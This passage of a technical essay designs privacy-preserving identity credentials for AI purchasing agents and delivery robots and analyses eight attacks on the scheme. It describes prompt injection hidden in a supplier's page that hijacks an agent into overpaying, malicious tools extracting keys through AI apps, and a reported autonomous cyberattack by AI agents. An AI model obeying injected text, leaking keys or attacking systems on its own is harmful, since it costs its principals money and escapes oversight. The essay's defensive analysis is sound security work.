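If something goes wrong, the bank can refuse new approvals at once, and any approval already issued expires within ten minutes. The credential works until midnight, so a thief could keep presenting it for up to 24 hours but couldn't pay for anything without the bank's approval. If credentials expired sooner, the insurer would learn more about when the agent was working.

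BBS is still a draft, so a designer who needs a working system now could use SD-JWT, with a separate credential for each shop. An agent that buys from five shops a week needs only five credentials. But the insurer could then recognise them, and an agent that a shop had blocked could return with another credential.

### What each party learns

| | Delivery robots | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
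| Counterpart | Another robot or a car learns that an approved machine is nearby and its next ten seconds of movement | The shop learns the goods, the address, that the buyer has insurance, and whether the same buyer returns |
| Eavesdropper | The same as the counterpart, for anyone in radio range | That the agent's network address contacted the shop, when, and how much data passed |
| Issuer | Which robots are active, but not where | The firm's name and the days on which it renews, but not the shops |
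| Bank | Not involved | The shop, price, time and address, but not the goods |
| Investigator | The operator, if both halves of the certification body cooperate, and then the route from the operator's log | The firm, from the bank's record of the payment, and then the person who gave the instruction |

The certification body splits its records between two halves, as SCMS does. The shop's side doesn't need this split, because the insurer cannot recognise its own credential in a BBS proof.

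Tracing a purchasing agent therefore depends on the payment. If an agent fills a thousand baskets to make the chairs look sold out and never pays, the insurer cannot match the name the agent gave the shop to a customer. The shop can block that name, but a court cannot find out whose it is. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose could identify the customer for the court, because it issues the names itself, but it could also link each customer's names to one another. For purchases, the payment record is probably enough. A service where agents contact strangers without paying would have a better reason to use the registry.

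### Eight attacks

| Attack | Delivery robots | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forged ID | Fails, because the forger has no issuer's signature | Fails for the same reason |
| Replay | Fails once the message is a second old | Fails, because each order has a new challenge |
| Stolen key | Succeeds for up to two hours | Succeeds for up to a day, and costs money if the thief also reaches the bank |
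| Lying insider | Succeeds where no camera can check | The firm can order goods and then blame the agent |
| Hijacked agent | Succeeds in the same way as a lying insider | Succeeds within the bank's limits |
| Many fake agents | Needs a stolen set of keys for each phantom | Needs an insured firm for each name, but anyone can browse in large numbers |
| Colluding services | Succeeds on quiet streets | Succeeds whenever goods go to the same address |
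| Compromised issuer | Can approve phantoms, but one half cannot trace routes | Can invent insured buyers, but cannot spend a real firm's money |

The hijacked agent is the most serious of these. If hidden text on a supplier's page gets the agent to send the printer paper elsewhere, the bank refuses the payment because the address is not on the firm's list. But the attacker could run a shop, or take over a supplier's, and have the agent pay £390 for a £20 chair that arrives at the right address. If the firm checks its invoices every four weeks, it could lose £1,600, at £400 a week, before anyone notices. Asking the owner to approve the first order from each new shop would block payments to the attacker's own shop, but not to an existing supplier's shop that the attacker has taken over.

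More history would help the bank. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks an agent's session, permissions and budget and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. A bank could similarly refuse a large order that followed a sudden change in a supplier's prices. These rules should run as ordinary software, because the hidden text that misleads the agent might also mislead a language model that sets the limits.

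Asking the firm's owner for approval works only if the requests are rare. NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading. If the agent places five orders a week and one in ten involves a new shop or address, the owner gets 26 requests a year, compared with 260 if the agent asked about every order.

Keys are also easier to steal from agents than from most software, because an agent can be talked into handing them over. The OpenID Foundation cites demonstrations by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which malicious tools extracted private login keys through the AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor. The foundation proposes storing keys in protected hardware, which stops a thief from copying them. Malicious software on the same computer could still use the keys to sign things for as long as it was running.

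Colluding shops hardly need the agent's ID to link Harlow's orders, because the delivery address is the same at both, and so is the payment card number if the shops receive it. The separate names protect the agent while it browses and when it buys something that needs no delivery. For an order of chairs to stay unlinkable, a carrier would have to hold the address and give the shop only a code for the parcel. The carrier could then see every order, and the bank would have to get the address from the carrier to check it.

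A lying robot can do only limited harm, because other robots use its broadcast to plan but rely on their own sensors to brake. It can still claim to be closer to the tree than it is and go first every time. If the certification body were compromised, receivers would have to stop trusting it, and every honest robot it had approved would lose its standing too. If receivers fetch the list of trusted issuers daily, phantom robots could keep appearing for up to 24 hours after the body is removed from the list.

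The table leaves out attackers who ignore the scheme. A jammer can block the broadcasts of every robot on a street. An AI agent can also break into a system without showing a credential, as in the recent cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which Hadfield and colleagues say OpenAI agents carried out autonomously. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI, but credentials would not have helped the investigators if the agents never showed them.

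### When the ID is missing or fails

An unverified message may make a robot more careful but never less. A robot that hears a forged message from behind a blind corner slows from 1.5 to 0.75 metres a second, but it doesn't give up its turn at the tree or assume that the corner is clear. Travelling 10 metres then takes 13.3 seconds instead of 6.7, so a forger can annoy people but can't stop deliveries.

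A robot that sees a machine without an ID has to guess that machine's path. It should add half a metre to its usual clearance, enough to cover a second of unexpected acceleration at 1 metre per second squared, and assume the other machine won't give way.

The shop has a harder problem, because a person shopping without an agent has no agent ID either. A low limit on every unidentified buyer would mostly restrict human shoppers. The shop could instead accept prepaid orders of up to £50 without an ID, and require the cardholder to confirm larger payments on a phone, as many banks do for online purchases. A hijacked or copied agent without access to the phone would be limited to orders of £50 or less.

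When an ID fails its check, the shop should send one new challenge in case the fault was innocent. After a second failure, it should treat the buyer like one with no ID. Harsher treatment would achieve little, since a dishonest agent could leave the ID out next time. The OpenID Foundation says systems must "fail closed" when they cannot verify an issuer, and must not quietly fall back on keys they stored earlier. The shop can follow this by refusing the larger order. A robot in an underpass has no connection and must use stored keys, so it needs a limit on their age, perhaps a day.

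### Exempting low-stakes uses

Agents mostly use the web to read. Requiring an ID for reading would prevent very little harm, and the records would show what people read. Hadfield and colleagues compare agents with people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. They want stricter checks for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. They also point out that identity systems can burden people who have to prove they are not agents.

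The main objection is that small actions add up. A buyer without an ID could split a £400 order into eight of £50, or use a thousand agents to buy all the chairs. A shop can reduce this by totalling unidentified orders for each delivery address and card over a week. It will miss a buyer with many cards and addresses, but those cost money, and the shop has still been paid for each chair.

Physical machines with little kinetic energy could be exempt from needing a certificate. A 30-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has ½ × 30 × 1.5² ≈ 34 joules, while a 3-kilogram toy moving at 1 metre a second has 1.5 joules. The toy does little damage when it hits someone, so requiring a certificate for it would be hard to justify. On a road, the danger is that a car swerves to avoid the machine, so the exemption should not apply there.

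### Where the scheme departs from published advice

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) contains the most detailed list of requirements, though it is mainly for companies that run their own agents.

| Published advice | Given by | In this scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents their own identifiers, bound to the user or operator | NIST | Followed, but the shop cannot see whom the agent is bound to |
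| Give each agent a persistent identity for its whole life | Coalition for Secure AI | Only in the firm's and the issuer's records |
| Keep the chain of delegation visible in credentials and logs | Coalition for Secure AI | In the firm's logs, not in what the shop receives |
| Register and monitor every agent | Coalition for Secure AI | Not for reading or small purchases |
| Limit unknown agents to conservative defaults, such as read-only access | Coalition for Secure AI | Small prepaid purchases as well |
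| Check the running code of high-risk agents | Coalition for Secure AI | Left out |
| Let most tokens expire within minutes | OpenID Foundation | Ten minutes for payments, up to a day for the credential |
| Keep track of forked, cloned and merged agents | Hadfield and colleagues | Only in the firm's logs |

The scheme departs from the coalition's advice on persistent identity and visible delegation because it is meant for different readers. A company's security team needs to reconstruct which agent did what and on whose authority, and it already knows the staff. A shop selling chairs doesn't need that information. A hospital, or a bank making a large transfer, may well need to know who authorised the agent, and the agent can then disclose more of its credential. The coalition's advice is the better starting point in those cases.

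Leaving out checks on running code is harder to defend. These checks would detect altered software, which is one reason a robot with valid certificates might broadcast false data. A certification body could reasonably require a check each time a robot renews its certificates, which would add nothing to the broadcast. The checks would be less useful for the purchasing agent because they cannot detect prompt injection.

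The scheme also uses newer cryptography than most standards work on agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies widely deployed standards such as OAuth and defines no new protocols. That draft was the basis of AIMS, which the IETF's WIMSE group has since adopted. A firm could follow it for the connections among its agent, its bank and its insurer, which all know the firm's name already, and would need BBS only for the proof to the shop.
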